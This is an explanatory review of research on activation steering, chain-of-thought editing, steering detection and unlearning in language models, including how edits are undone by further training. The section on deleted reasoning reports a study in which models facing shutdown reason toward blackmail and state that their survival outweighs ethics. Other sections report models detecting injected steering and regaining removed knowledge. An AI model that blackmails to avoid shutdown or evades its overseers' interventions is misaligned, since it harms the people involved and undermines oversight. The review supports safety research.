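Zeroing the 26 features removed only a quarter of the restarts, though the comparison with random features shows that this wasn't a general effect of ablation. Only about half of the 26 were clearly more active in off-topic text, and zeroing the others reduced recoveries about as much, so the features don't simply detect off-topic text. On 20 new questions, zeroing all 26 lowered the number of recoveries from about 12 in 239 responses to about 9 in 238, but these counts are too small to tell much.

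The prompt had a far larger effect than the ablation, though about half of the restarts still succeeded, as before. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples of self-correction similarly made it start over more often under steering but did not make it better at recovering. It seems easier to make a model announce a correction than to make the correction work while the steering continues.

### Deleted reasoning that comes back

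Researchers can also intervene while a model writes by editing its text, but the model can undo that too. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so a researcher can delete a step and let the model continue. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Branches* with four reasoning models, using a fictional office scenario in which an AI assistant reads company emails showing that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. They collected 20 chains of thought per model that ended in blackmail, cut each one off at every sentence in turn, and had the model continue 100 times from each cut.

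The deleted idea often came back a few sentences later. The researchers therefore kept deleting and resampling until it stopped coming back, and they called the number of interventions this took the idea's resilience. Statements of self-preservation, such as the claim that the assistant's survival outweighs other ethical concerns, disappeared after about one to four interventions. Planning statements were harder to remove.

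The researchers measured a sentence's effect as the KL divergence between the model's final decisions with the sentence and without it. When they required only that the replacement sentence have a different meaning, every type of sentence seemed about equally important. When they also required that the original idea never return later in the text, plans looked more important than other sentences, and self-preservation had almost no effect (a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Ablating a single attention head gives misleading results in the same way when a backup takes over.

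A deleted idea may reappear because the model arrives at the same plan again from the emails still in the prompt, not because it is responding to the deletion. In that case, changing the prompt would remove the source of the idea, which repeatedly deleting the sentence leaves in place.

Inserted text can also fail, but it works better when the model could plausibly have written it. Macar and colleagues added sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other options at influential points in the reasoning. They wrote some by hand, took some from other chains of thought, and got the rest by resampling the model at that point until it produced a sentence with the right meaning. In the blackmail scenario, about a quarter of the handwritten and borrowed sentences had no visible effect on the reasoning around them, compared with 11% of the resampled ones. The handwritten and borrowed sentences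 also changed the final decision little on average, while resampled ones sometimes eliminated blackmail.

The same loop can preserve an intervention after it ends. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions along with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They chose 40 chains of thought that reached the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint, and moved increasingly long portions of them into a prompt that had no hint. The longer the portion, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the bias usually built up gradually over many sentences. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that failed lines of reasoning lowered accuracy even after the model had abandoned them, and that deleting them from the text raised it again.

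### Whether a model can detect the push itself

Text alone can cause a restart, but a model might also detect steering in its activations. Researchers usually test this by telling the model that they may have injected a thought, adding a concept's direction to its residual stream, and asking whether it detects anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes detected the injection and never claimed one when there was none. Some detections came late in the response, especially when the injection was in later layers. After one such injection, the model denied detecting anything, then corrected itself and named amphitheaters. A model that reports the injection only after it has begun to talk about the concept may be inferring the injection from its own words.

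*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) has better evidence of internal detection. It describes a circuit in the 62-layer model Gemma 3 27B in which some features soon after the injection layer respond to disturbances along many directions and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer "No". At a moderate injection strength, the model reported 10.8% of injections and gave no false alarms. After the researchers removed the direction that leads the model to refuse requests, it reported 63.8%, with false alarms in 7.3% of control trials. Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma answered "yes" about 40% of the time with or without an injection. In another model, whose training stages are public, reliable detection first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

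A model can detect steering internally even when it rarely reports it. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model normally denied that anyone had injected a concept into its earlier context. Its middle layers nevertheless carried a clear sign of detection, which faded in the last layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that training can make much smaller models detect steering reliably.

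Models can detect and control their activity along some directions better than others. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave Llama models sentences labeled according to the model's own activity along a chosen direction. From these examples the models learned to predict the label for new sentences and, to some extent, to write sentences that moved their activity the requested way. They did best with directions that had a clear meaning or accounted for much of the variation in activity between sentences, which are also the directions a developer is most likely to steer.

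None of these experiments tests whether detection leads to resistance, because the researchers asked the models to report a push rather than to overcome it. McKenzie and colleagues can also explain the restarts without internal detection. The results are still a warning for anyone who relies on steering in safety tests, since a prompt or extra training can greatly improve detection.

### Steering as a control problem

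If the layers and text counteract steering, one answer is to adjust the steering. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard engineering tool for this, a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. The developer's steering acts as the controller, and any counteracting effect from the layers is the disturbance.

Common steering methods start from two sets of texts, for example toxic and harmless ones. At each layer k, the researcher subtracts the average activation on the toxic texts from the average on the harmless ones. The result, r(k), is the gap that steering should close. Ordinary steering adds a fixed multiple of r(k), which is proportional control. PID steering adds

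u(k) = Kp × r(k) + Ki × [r(0) + … + r(k − 1)] + Kd × [r(k) − r(k − 1)],

where Kp, Ki and Kd are constants that the researcher chooses. The first term responds to the present gap, the second to the sum of the gaps at earlier layers, and the third to how fast the gap is changing.

Nguyen and colleagues approximate the change in the average gap e from one layer to the next as

e(k + 1) = A(k) × [e(k) − u(k)] + w(k).

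A(k) describes how the layer passes on a small change, and w(k) is a disturbance caused by differences in how prompts behave. Consider a one-dimensional example with A = 1, a constant disturbance of 1 and a starting gap of 10. With Kp = 0.5 and no other terms, each layer halves the gap and then adds 1, so the gap falls from 10 to 6, 4, 3 and 2.5, and eventually settles at 2. At that point the correction is 1, which exactly offsets the disturbance. The remaining gap is called the steady-state error. A larger Kp shrinks it but can't remove it, because a proportional controller makes no correction when the gap is zero.

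Adding an integral term with Ki = 0.1 changes the sequence of gaps to 10, 6, 3, 0.9, −0.45. The gap overshoots to about −1.6 and then returns to zero, because the integral term cancels the constant disturbance. The derivative term is meant to limit the overshoot by slowing the correction when the gap is closing fast. In the full model, the integral term can cancel only disturbances along directions that steering can influence.

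Nguyen and colleagues confirmed this pattern in a randomly initialized network of 150 layers and in a trained Qwen model. A typical model has far fewer layers in which to settle (Llama-3-8B has 32), so the practical gains matter more than the long-run theory. The team had two steered models continue 1,000 prompts that tend to draw toxic text, and averaged the results over ten runs. Of the proportional methods in the study, the table shows the one that did best on this measure of toxicity. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts Wikipedia sentences, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

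| Model and steering | Toxic continuations | Perplexity | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, none | 4.17% | 13.98 | 53.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, proportional | 0.68% | 14.92 | 51.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, PID | 0.51% | 15.22 | 51.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, none | 5.80% | 9.06 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, proportional | 1.21% | 9.83 | 64.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, PID | 0.72% | 9.56 | 64.5 |

PID steering cut toxicity by a factor of about eight in both models and made the other measures slightly worse. Most of the reduction came from the proportional term. The other two terms lowered toxicity by a further 0.17 percentage points in Gemma and 0.49 in Llama, about the size of the variation between runs.

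"Time" in these equations is depth in the network. The researchers compute r(k) on training texts, one layer at a time, with the steering of the earlier layers already in place. They then store the vectors and add them to every new input. The feedback operates only while the vectors are being computed, so despite the paper's title, the controller doesn't respond to the answer the model is writing, even if that answer drifts back to its old subject.

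The calibration helps within a forward pass because it measures how much of the earlier pushes remains at each layer and makes up for what the layers undo on average. It can't adjust for an unusual prompt or for a sentence in which the model corrects itself.

Other methods do use the live activations. Directional ablation removes whatever part of the current vector lies along a chosen direction, so it subtracts more when that part is larger. This is closer to holding a value fixed than to adding to it. Nguyen and colleagues also describe two controllers, both from 2024, that act at every step of writing. LiSeCo moves the activations back into a region that a linear test classifies as safe. RE-CONTROL trains a small model to predict from the current activations how good the outcome will be, then adjusts the activations to raise the predicted quality. Both controllers use feedback in the full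 sense, though Nguyen and colleagues note that LiSeCo's guarantees are local and don't cover stability over a long text.

### Which layers to steer

Steering can also fail because it is applied at the wrong layer, which is easy to mistake for the model counteracting it. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, searched for the best layer and strength for 20 concepts in three models. The best layer varied so much between concepts that testing them all at one layer, as many studies do, can make a direction that works at another layer look useless.

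They also found a way to narrow the search that takes little compute. For each layer, they took many pairs of prompts, one that called for the concept and one that didn't, and measured how consistent the difference in activation at the last token of the prompt was across pairs. Searching only the 15 layers with the most consistent differences reduced the average number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best result from 13.7 to 8.2. The final result was almost unchanged on average, but in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept it was noticeably worse, by up to 10.8 points on a 100-point scale.

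Some concepts stayed hard to steer even at their best layer. For these, the right direction changed from one question to the next, so a single average vector fitted none of the questions well. The same problem could arise within a long answer as the subject moves away from the point where the vector worked, though Robertson and colleagues didn't test this.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, steered Llama-3.1-8B towards deception, sycophancy and treating a situation as high-stakes. They steered blocks of five layers because the effect was spread over neighboring layers. Steering worked best at layers 11–15 for deception and 6–10 for the other two behaviors. Detection worked best at layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for treating a situation as high-stakes, so for the last two, the best layer for detection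 came well after the best layers for steering. A developer who steers where detection works best may therefore intervene too late.

Bajwa and Poesio chose the best blocks by how far steering changed the model's yes-or-no judgment of a transcript. They report that when the model wrote its own replies, steering usually changed its behavior very little. On two new sets of deception scenarios, for example, the judged level of deception moved by at most 1.4 points on a ten-point scale. A layer chosen for its effect on one predicted token may be a poor choice for steering a whole answer.

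Steering at an early layer leaves more layers for the concept to shape the output, but also more layers for the model to counteract it. McKenzie and colleagues suggest this is why recoveries were clearer when they steered Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33 than at layer 50. Gemma-2-27B also recovered more often when steered at layer 22 than at layer 34. The evidence is weak because the team tried few layers and picked the ones that showed recoveries best.

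Steering every layer is a poor way around this. In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) compared a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. The two groups overlapped along the steering direction in the early layers, lay on opposite sides of zero in the middle layers, and became less separated towards the end. Dang and Ngo steer only the layers where the two groups' averages have opposite signs. They also rotate the activation vector towards the target, which preserves its length, whereas adding a vector usually changes it. Across eight models and every angle they tried, perplexity stayed below the level they treat as a sign of collapse. With two earlier methods that steer all layers, it often exceeded that level, especially in small models. The new method differs in both the layers it steers and its use of rotation, so this comparison can't show which of the two protects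 coherence.

### How long to push, and how hard

McKenzie and colleagues steered every token of the answer, and Bajwa and Poesio steered the prompt as well. Steering only the first few tokens of the answer would disturb the model less. The effect could still last, because the words the model writes under steering stay in the text and later tokens can attend to the altered vectors at those positions.

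The control with off-topic openings gives some idea of how much the text already written affects what follows once steering stops. The model openly started over in at most 13.5% of cases, but it is unknown how many of the other answers returned to the question without saying so. In the experiment with hints, text written under the hint kept working without the hint, and more of this text worked better. Brief steering is therefore most likely to have a lasting effect if the early words commit the model to something, such as a plan or a line of argument, and nothing in the prompt conflicts with it. An irrelevant topic conflicts with the whole question, so it would probably need steering throughout.

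Pushing harder to overcome opposition works only within a narrow range of strengths. Bajwa and Poesio scaled their vectors so that a strength of 1 moves the average activation from "behavior absent" to "behavior present". On arithmetic questions, one of their vectors at half strength left sycophancy near its baseline of about 1 out of 10, with a coherence score of 9.2. At strength 1, sycophancy rose to 9.4 and coherence fell to 4.2. At strength 2, coherence fell to 1.0, the bottom of the scale, and the sycophancy disappeared too. They applied a full-strength push at each of five consecutive layers, and since the residual stream carries each push forward, the total may have been well over the intended amount. Computing each layer's push with the earlier ones in place, as Nguyen and colleagues do, would avoid this overshoot.

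For a long answer, the evidence best supports steering moderately at every token, in layers chosen by their effect on generated text. Stronger steering alone can't make the effect last, because the text becomes incoherent before the steering is strong enough to stop the model from drifting back.

Asking for the steered behavior in the prompt should help more than steering harder, because it changes the target that the model returns to. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that prompts could suppress recoveries, but they tested only prompts that encouraged the model to stay on topic. A developer could also watch for sentences in which the model corrects itself and resample them, as Macar and colleagues did to keep deleted ideas from returning. This breaks the loop in the text, the only place where it can be broken, and reduces coherence little because the model writes the replacement itself. Resampling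 takes a lot of computation, and Macar and colleagues consider their method better suited to offline analysis than to real-time monitoring.

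## How further training undoes an edit

Further training can undo an edit to a model's weights because each update is computed only to lower the error on the training data, and nothing preserves the edit.

### Why training finds a way back

Suppose a model answers a question through two routes. Its earlier layers recognize the question and send a signal of 1 along a main route, which has a weight of 0.8, and a signal of 0.5 along a side route, which has a weight of 0.4. Each route multiplies its signal by its weight, and the output is the sum, 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1, which is the right answer. If a researcher sets the main weight to zero, the output drops to 0.2 and the error is 0.8.

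Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the signal that reaches that weight. If the researcher holds the main weight at zero and the learning rate is 0.4, the first update adds 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.16 to the side weight. The output rises to 0.28, and each later update removes a tenth of the remaining error. The side weight approaches 2, five times its old value, where it produces the correct output without the main weight.

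If training can change both weights, each update halves the error. The table also shows a model that never learned the answer. Its output starts at 0.2 too, by guessing, but its earlier layers barely respond to the question and send signals a tenth as strong.

| Remaining error | At the start | After 1 update | After 5 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited model, both weights free | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
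| Edited model, main weight held at zero | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Model that never learned the answer | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

A real network would strengthen its weak signals as it trained, so it would learn faster than in the last row. But it would first have to learn to recognize the question, which the edited model can still do because the edit removed only one weight and left everything that feeds into it in place.

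Relearning restores the answer, but more of it now comes from the side route. With both weights free to change, the main weight ends at 0.64 and the side weight at 0.72, so the side route's share of the output grows from 20% to 36%.

The forgotten question doesn't have to appear in the training data either. Suppose another question sends a signal of 1 along the main route and nothing along the side route, and its right answer is 0.8. The edit spoiled this answer too. Training on this question alone brings the main weight back to 0.8, and the forgotten answer returns in full. In this model, an update on one question changes the output on another by

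learning rate × error on the trained question × overlap,

where the overlap multiplies the two questions' signals on each route and adds the products. Nothing returns if the overlap is zero, or if the edited model makes no error on the new data.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a related account for language models. Unlearning can make a forgotten answer unlikely while leaving intact the structure that earlier training built for it. Further training on a related text may then push the model towards that structure more strongly than away from it, even if the text contains none of the deleted examples. The theory covers only knowledge gained through fine-tuning, because its assumptions don't hold for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns most of what it knows.

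### Removing half of a model's neurons

In an early demonstration, Lo and colleagues zeroed the half of DistilBERT's neurons most tied to place names. The F1 score fell to 0.034 but recovered to 0.915 after two epochs (passes through the training data).

The researchers also found that, after retraining, the neurons that responded most distinctively to place names were mostly in earlier layers. The last layer's share of them fell from 22% to 9%, while the share in layer 4 of 6 rose from 14% to 20%. Neurons that took up the concept also tended to have responded to something similar before. One neuron in layer 5 had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian", among other words. After two epochs its strongest responses included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus", and after eight epochs it responded to "Maltese" and "Malaysian" as well as to "Bronze" and "Egyptian". Lo and colleagues suggest that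 such neurons were already primed to relearn the concept, but they caution that the link is weak.

The control experiment complicates this account. The researchers used DistilGPT2, a small model that predicts the next token, and compared removing the neurons tied to place names with removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| DistilGPT2's F1 score | Place-name neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
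|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After removal | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs of retraining | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs of retraining | 0.507 | 0.453 |

If the task depended on the chosen neurons, removing them should have done more damage than removing random ones, but it did far less. Lo and colleagues nevertheless say that the drop confirms they removed important features. The scores after eight epochs are also higher than the original ones, so the original model had not finished learning the task, and part of the "recovery" came from more training. The tables are inconsistent about where the concept was before pruning, with 26% of the most responsive neurons in DistilGPT2's last layer in one table and 7% in another. The columns of one table may have been swapped.

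DistilBERT's collapse was much larger, but the main text reports no random control for that model, so losing any half of its neurons might have had the same effect. The speed of recovery is also hard to interpret. DistilBERT originally needed only three epochs to learn the task, so two epochs of retraining may have taught it the task again using whatever general knowledge of language had survived. The experiment shows that a model can regain an ability after losing half its neurons, but not that the ability had survived in the other half.

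### Answers that return from other text

Stronger evidence comes from models that recover specific facts without being trained on them again. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel reproduced it after fine-tuning on general descriptions of the characters. Another model that had unlearned exam questions about business recovered the answers after training on subjects such as chemistry.

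In an earlier benchmark, training on text about a related topic restored the most of what an edit had removed. Yoon and colleagues found that the benchmark's training sets differed in size, so some models had received more updates than others. When they repeated the comparison with an equal number of updates and recorded the highest recovery at any point in training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, even meaningless Latin filler restored about as much as text about the characters. But the score measures overlap with the original model's wording, so some of the increase could come from the model regaining its usual style.

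The team's main experiment avoids this problem by counting only exact names. It used a model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and then unlearned ten of them. The target questions asked for an author's full name, given details such as a birthplace and date of birth. One retraining set asked other questions about the same authors, such as which city a named author was born in. The other set asked for the full names of authors the model had never unlearned.

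Under all three unlearning methods, training on questions about other authors' names restored more of the forgotten names than training on questions about the forgotten authors. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, the questions about other authors' names brought forgotten names back within a few updates. The questions about the forgotten authors restored nothing, even though they contained the names the model had to recall. Training on other authors' names can't teach a model these invented ones, so the forgotten names must still have been in the weights.

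Yoon and colleagues conclude that similar sentence structure matters more than a similar topic. They found that training on the similarly worded questions moved the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the forgotten questions would. This corresponds to a large overlap in the two-route model. Apparently, the unlearning weakened the model's ability to answer questions of the form "What is the full name of...", and training on that form restored the ability for everyone.

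Image models behave similarly. According to *When Forgotten Facts Return*, Siddiqui and colleagues found in 2025 that, for most unlearning methods, training a model only on the data it was meant to keep restored the forgotten data. This did not happen in a model retrained without the forgotten data. Training on data new to the model restored less.

Training on other text doesn't always undo an edit. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a four-layer model with about 810,000 parameters to recite a secret sentence, then edited it so that it no longer did. Fifty steps of training on ordinary background text never raised the probability of the secret above 0.3%. Training on the secret itself raised it above 90% in one to three steps, whether the edit had changed the attention weights, the MLP layers, both, or the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the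 input).

Rupa and Andy's relearning test shows that none of these edits makes the secret hard to put back. It doesn't establish their claim that a secret which returns in one training step was never removed, because they report no figure for a model that never knew the secret, and a model this small might memorize one sentence almost as quickly. The unedited model also took two steps to "recover" a secret it already knew, so the differences between one, two and three steps mean little.

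### Suppressed or erased

Knowledge is suppressed if the model still holds it but doesn't express it, and erased if the model has no advantage over one that never learned it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) adds a middle level, in which the internal traces weaken but don't disappear. In its survey of research up to mid-2026, no family of methods reliably erases knowledge in the strict sense. Suppression may be enough to stop a chatbot from reciting a copyrighted page to ordinary users, but it gives little protection once someone else can train the model.

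The simplest check is to look at answers that the model ranks highly but doesn't give. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026), searching an unlearned model's output probabilities recovered nearly 97% of the postcodes it had supposedly forgotten. Unlearning had lowered the right answers in the ranking but not removed them.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations to detect some property. Rupa and Andy trained probes to tell text the model had memorized from similar text it had not, then tested them on passages not used to train the probes. The table gives results for a version of their small model that had memorized nine secrets. One method in the table edits the weights that store the secrets. Another, distillation, trains the model to imitate a "clean teacher", a model of the same design that never memorized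 any secrets.

| Model | Probability of reciting a secret | Highest probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.98 | 1.000 |
| After weight editing | 0.00008 | 1.000 |
| After distillation | 0.00003 | 0.922 |
| Clean teacher | 0.000007 | 0.661 |

The distilled model behaves almost exactly like its teacher, but its activations still resemble those it had before distillation. Testing only its outputs would not reveal this resemblance.

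These probes detect that a text was memorized, not what it says. When Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction from one layer of Pythia-70M, the model kept reciting its memorized texts, and the average probability per token fell by at most 11%. A probe can therefore read a signal that doesn't produce the recitation. Some of the signal is also unrelated to memory, since a Pythia-70M with random weights showed more than half of the average effect.

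Erasing a signal should bring a probe's accuracy close to chance, not below it. After Rupa and Andy trained Pythia-70M to hide the signal, one probe put every test passage in the wrong class, for an accuracy of zero. An auditor could mistake this for complete erasure, even though reversing the probe's answers would classify every passage correctly.

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, tested whether the arrangement of activations predicts what an attacker can recover. For each question, they subtracted a model's activations on an anonymous version from its activations on a version that named the subject. If the model has learned about the subject, these differences should point in similar directions across questions. In all ten models, the differences were more scattered for invented authors than for Harry Potter.

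The team then examined about 45 unlearned models. The more scattered a model's differences were, the harder it was to make the model recall the subject by putting examples in the prompt, with a correlation of about −0.5. This leaves most of the variation unexplained, and for other attacks the relationship could run the opposite way. None of the four attacks involved further training, so the study doesn't show whether the geometry predicts relearning.

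The most direct test compares relearning in the edited model with relearning in a model retrained without the material. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran this test on image classifiers in *SoK*, using a recovery procedure that could move the weights only a limited distance. Models edited by gradient ascent, or by estimating and subtracting the influence of the unwanted examples, differed clearly from the retrained model, while one edited by ordinary fine-tuning on the remaining data stayed close to it.

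Starting accuracy matters in such comparisons. Suppose an unlearned model gets 40% of four-option questions right and a model that never saw the material gets 25%. The unlearned model might reach 60% sooner just because it started closer. A fairer test starts both models at the same accuracy and gives them the same training, as in the two-route example. If the unlearned model still improves faster, it has kept something that didn't show up in its answers.

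Slow relearning can be poor evidence of erasure, because unlearning can damage a model so badly that it learns everything slowly. In Rupa and Andy's experiments, gradient ascent raised Pythia-70M's perplexity on other text from 191 to more than 10,000. Teaching both models some unrelated new facts would show whether the slowness was general.

### Supplying a trait so that the weights don't learn it

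Training changes the weights only as much as needed to reduce the error. Developers can therefore keep an unwanted trait out of a model by supplying the trait themselves during training, so that the weights don't have to change to produce it.

The trait in most of this work is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. A model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as insecure code, can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Anthropic proposed preventative steering as a defense in its 2025 research on persona vectors. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues tested it independently in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). They computed an "evil" vector by subtracting the model's average activations under a helpful prompt from those under an evil one. They then steered the model with this vector at a chosen layer throughout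 fine-tuning, and stopped steering after training.

Adding a trait through a vector during training can reduce how much of it the model learns. Suppose the training data favor a trait level of 1, the model starts at 0, and the vector supplies 0.8. Training then has to add only 0.2 through the weights. When the developer removes the vector, the trait level is 0.2, whereas ordinary training would have left it at 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) similarly explains that the vector removes the model's need to shift in the trait's direction to fit the data.

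Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four sets of subtly harmful answers. They then measured how often it gave harmful answers, both to general questions and to questions about the subject of its training data.

| Training data | General questions: ordinary training | General questions: preventative steering | Trained subject: ordinary training | Trained subject: preventative steering |
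|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

Preventative steering reduced harmful answers to general questions by 96.6% on average. But in three of the four subjects, the model also learned much less of what the data were meant to teach. This would happen if the vector already produced part of the behavior being taught. Bad legal advice is itself somewhat "evil", so the weights would have had less to learn. Steering did no damage on harmless tasks such as answering questions in Faroese.

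The vector did, however, interfere with reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own answers. Without the vector, this training raised a smaller Qwen model's accuracy on math problems from 66% to 91%. With the vector at a strength of 1, accuracy stayed at 66%, and at a strength of 5 it fell to 38%. The model may have learned to solve problems in an altered state that no longer existed once the vector was removed.

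Changing the training data worked nearly as well. Mixing in 5% of carefully chosen ordinary examples reduced harmful answers to general questions by 94.3%, and the model still learned the narrow task. The answers were less coherent than with preventative steering, though no worse overall than after ordinary training.

### Closing a route during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes a direction, whereas preventative steering adds one. A researcher identifies the direction of an unwanted concept and deletes it from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning. The model can't lower its error by using that direction, so it has to learn the task another way. In the two-route model, the researcher holds the main weight at zero and the side route takes over. The method is designed to cause this shift, which an unlearning researcher wants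 to prevent.

In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) describe two limits of deleting a concept's direction. First, the researcher has to know in advance which concept will cause trouble, which is not always possible, since emergent misalignment came as a surprise. Second, the deletion also removes any legitimate use the model had for the direction, which can make the model worse at the task.

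Their alternative filters the weight updates instead of changing the activations. They fine-tune the model once in the ordinary way, find the strongest single pattern in the weight changes, and discard that model. Then they start again, removing the part of each update that follows the pattern. This assumes that the unwanted trait pushes the weights the same way on every example, while the task is varied and spreads its changes over many directions. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code, the method removed all the measured misalignment and kept 98% of the performance on the task. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, it cut misalignment to about a fifth.

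Blocking one way for training to produce a trait helps only if training can't produce it another way. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested this in *BLOCK-EM*. They compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after fine-tuning on bad financial advice to find sparse-autoencoder features in layer 20 that had changed. They kept 20 features for which steering with the feature made the original model misbehave and steering against it reduced the fine-tuned model's misbehavior. They then fine-tuned the original model again, adding a penalty whenever one of these features moved in the harmful direction from its original value.

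After one epoch of ordinary training, 40% of answers to general questions were misaligned. A strong penalty on 20 features reduced this to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. A more moderate penalty on the same features, tested in six subjects, reduced misalignment by 93% on average and raised incoherent answers by only 2.7 percentage points. Penalizing fewer features worked less well, and results improved sharply at about 13 features. The last three features added to reach that number had little effect when penalized alone, so the benefit came from penalizing enough features rather than a crucial few.

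With more training, the misalignment came back, reaching about 32% in one model after two epochs, even though the penalized features' activations stayed low throughout. To find the new route, Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all the layers after layer 20. The misalignment still returned, so those layers didn't need to change. But when they replaced the model's layer-20 activations with those of the original model at every token it wrote, the misalignment disappeared. The harmful signal was therefore still passing through layer 20, in directions that the penalty didn't cover.

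A new search of that layer found 20 more features that could induce or reduce misalignment, with a little over half the effect of the original set. Penalizing both sets kept misalignment lower during long training than penalizing the original set alone.

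## Where to remove knowledge so that it stays removed

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalized 20 features in one layer, misalignment eventually came back through other directions in the same layer. Whether an edit lasts may therefore depend on where a developer makes it. The options range from changing a few layers of a finished model to changing its training data.

### Editing the layers that look up a fact

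A language model uses two stages to predict which sport an athlete plays. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) call them fact lookup and extraction in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. During fact lookup, some MLP layers add facts about the athlete, including the sport, to the residual stream at the athlete's name. During extraction, later attention heads and MLP layers carry the sport to the last token and turn it into a prediction.

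Most methods for locating a fact rank components by their effect on the output, and Guo and colleagues argue that this favors extraction. Editing extraction blocks the usual way of expressing the sport but leaves it in the residual stream, where other components can read it, whereas editing lookup keeps it out of the stream. Editing extraction is like zeroing the main weight in the earlier two-route example, while editing lookup is like weakening the signals that feed both routes.

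To find the lookup layers, the researchers trained probes to predict the sport from the activations at each layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. For more varied facts, they used path patching to identify the components that affect the answer directly, then the MLP layers that affect it most through those components.

They trained Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, and also trained them on other athletes and ordinary text to limit side effects. When asked about the sport in multiple-choice form, the models edited at lookup gave the new answer more often than models edited elsewhere, by a margin of more than 40%.

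The researchers then retrained the models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. One athlete's sport doesn't reveal another's, so a correct answer about an athlete in the second half suggests that the model still stored that athlete's sport. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the forgotten sports after edits guided by causal tracing, which ranks components by their effect on the output. After lookup edits, it recovered about 20%.

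The relearning result depends on this one task. When the researchers edited every athlete in a sport, all the models relearned easily, because a few examples were enough to suggest the answer for the rest. On the more varied facts, no model relearned anything, regardless of where it had been edited. The 20% is also hard to interpret. Guessing among three sports would be right about a third of the time, so if the figure is an accuracy, the models were probably still giving the false answers they had learned. Consistent with this, probes on the activations found the false sport earlier and more consistently after lookup edits than after any other edit. Probes on early layers still found the true sport almost every time after edits guided by the output. A lookup edit may therefore last partly because it puts a new answer where the old one was.

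### The dispute over location

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, question whether the location matters at all. They began by using each of three published methods for locating knowledge to pick the 10% of MLP neurons that seemed most relevant. They then unlearned by changing only the vectors that those neurons add to the residual stream. With all three methods, unlearning worked less well than with a randomly chosen 10% of neurons.

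The methods might have picked the wrong neurons, so the researchers planted knowledge in neurons they had chosen. They first trained models on 3,600 questions and answers about invented authors. They then picked 10% of the neurons at random and taught the models another 400 answers by changing only those neurons' vectors. To unlearn the 400 answers, they changed either the same vectors or an equal number of other vectors.

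Knowing the true location made almost no difference to unlearning. On Llama-3.1-8B with a common unlearning method, the area under the curve of forgetting against retention (higher is better) was 0.619 for the true location and 0.625 for the wrong one. The p-value was above 0.3 in all 16 comparisons, which covered four unlearning methods, two models and two measures. With only five runs per comparison, the tests could have missed a small difference, but the average gap in area was never more than 0.018.

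This conflicts less with Guo and colleagues' result than it seems to, partly because the two studies compared different kinds of location. Lee, Hwang and colleagues drew both sets of neurons at random from the whole model, so the two sets probably included similar shares of lookup and extraction. Guo and colleagues compared the lookup stage with the extraction stage.

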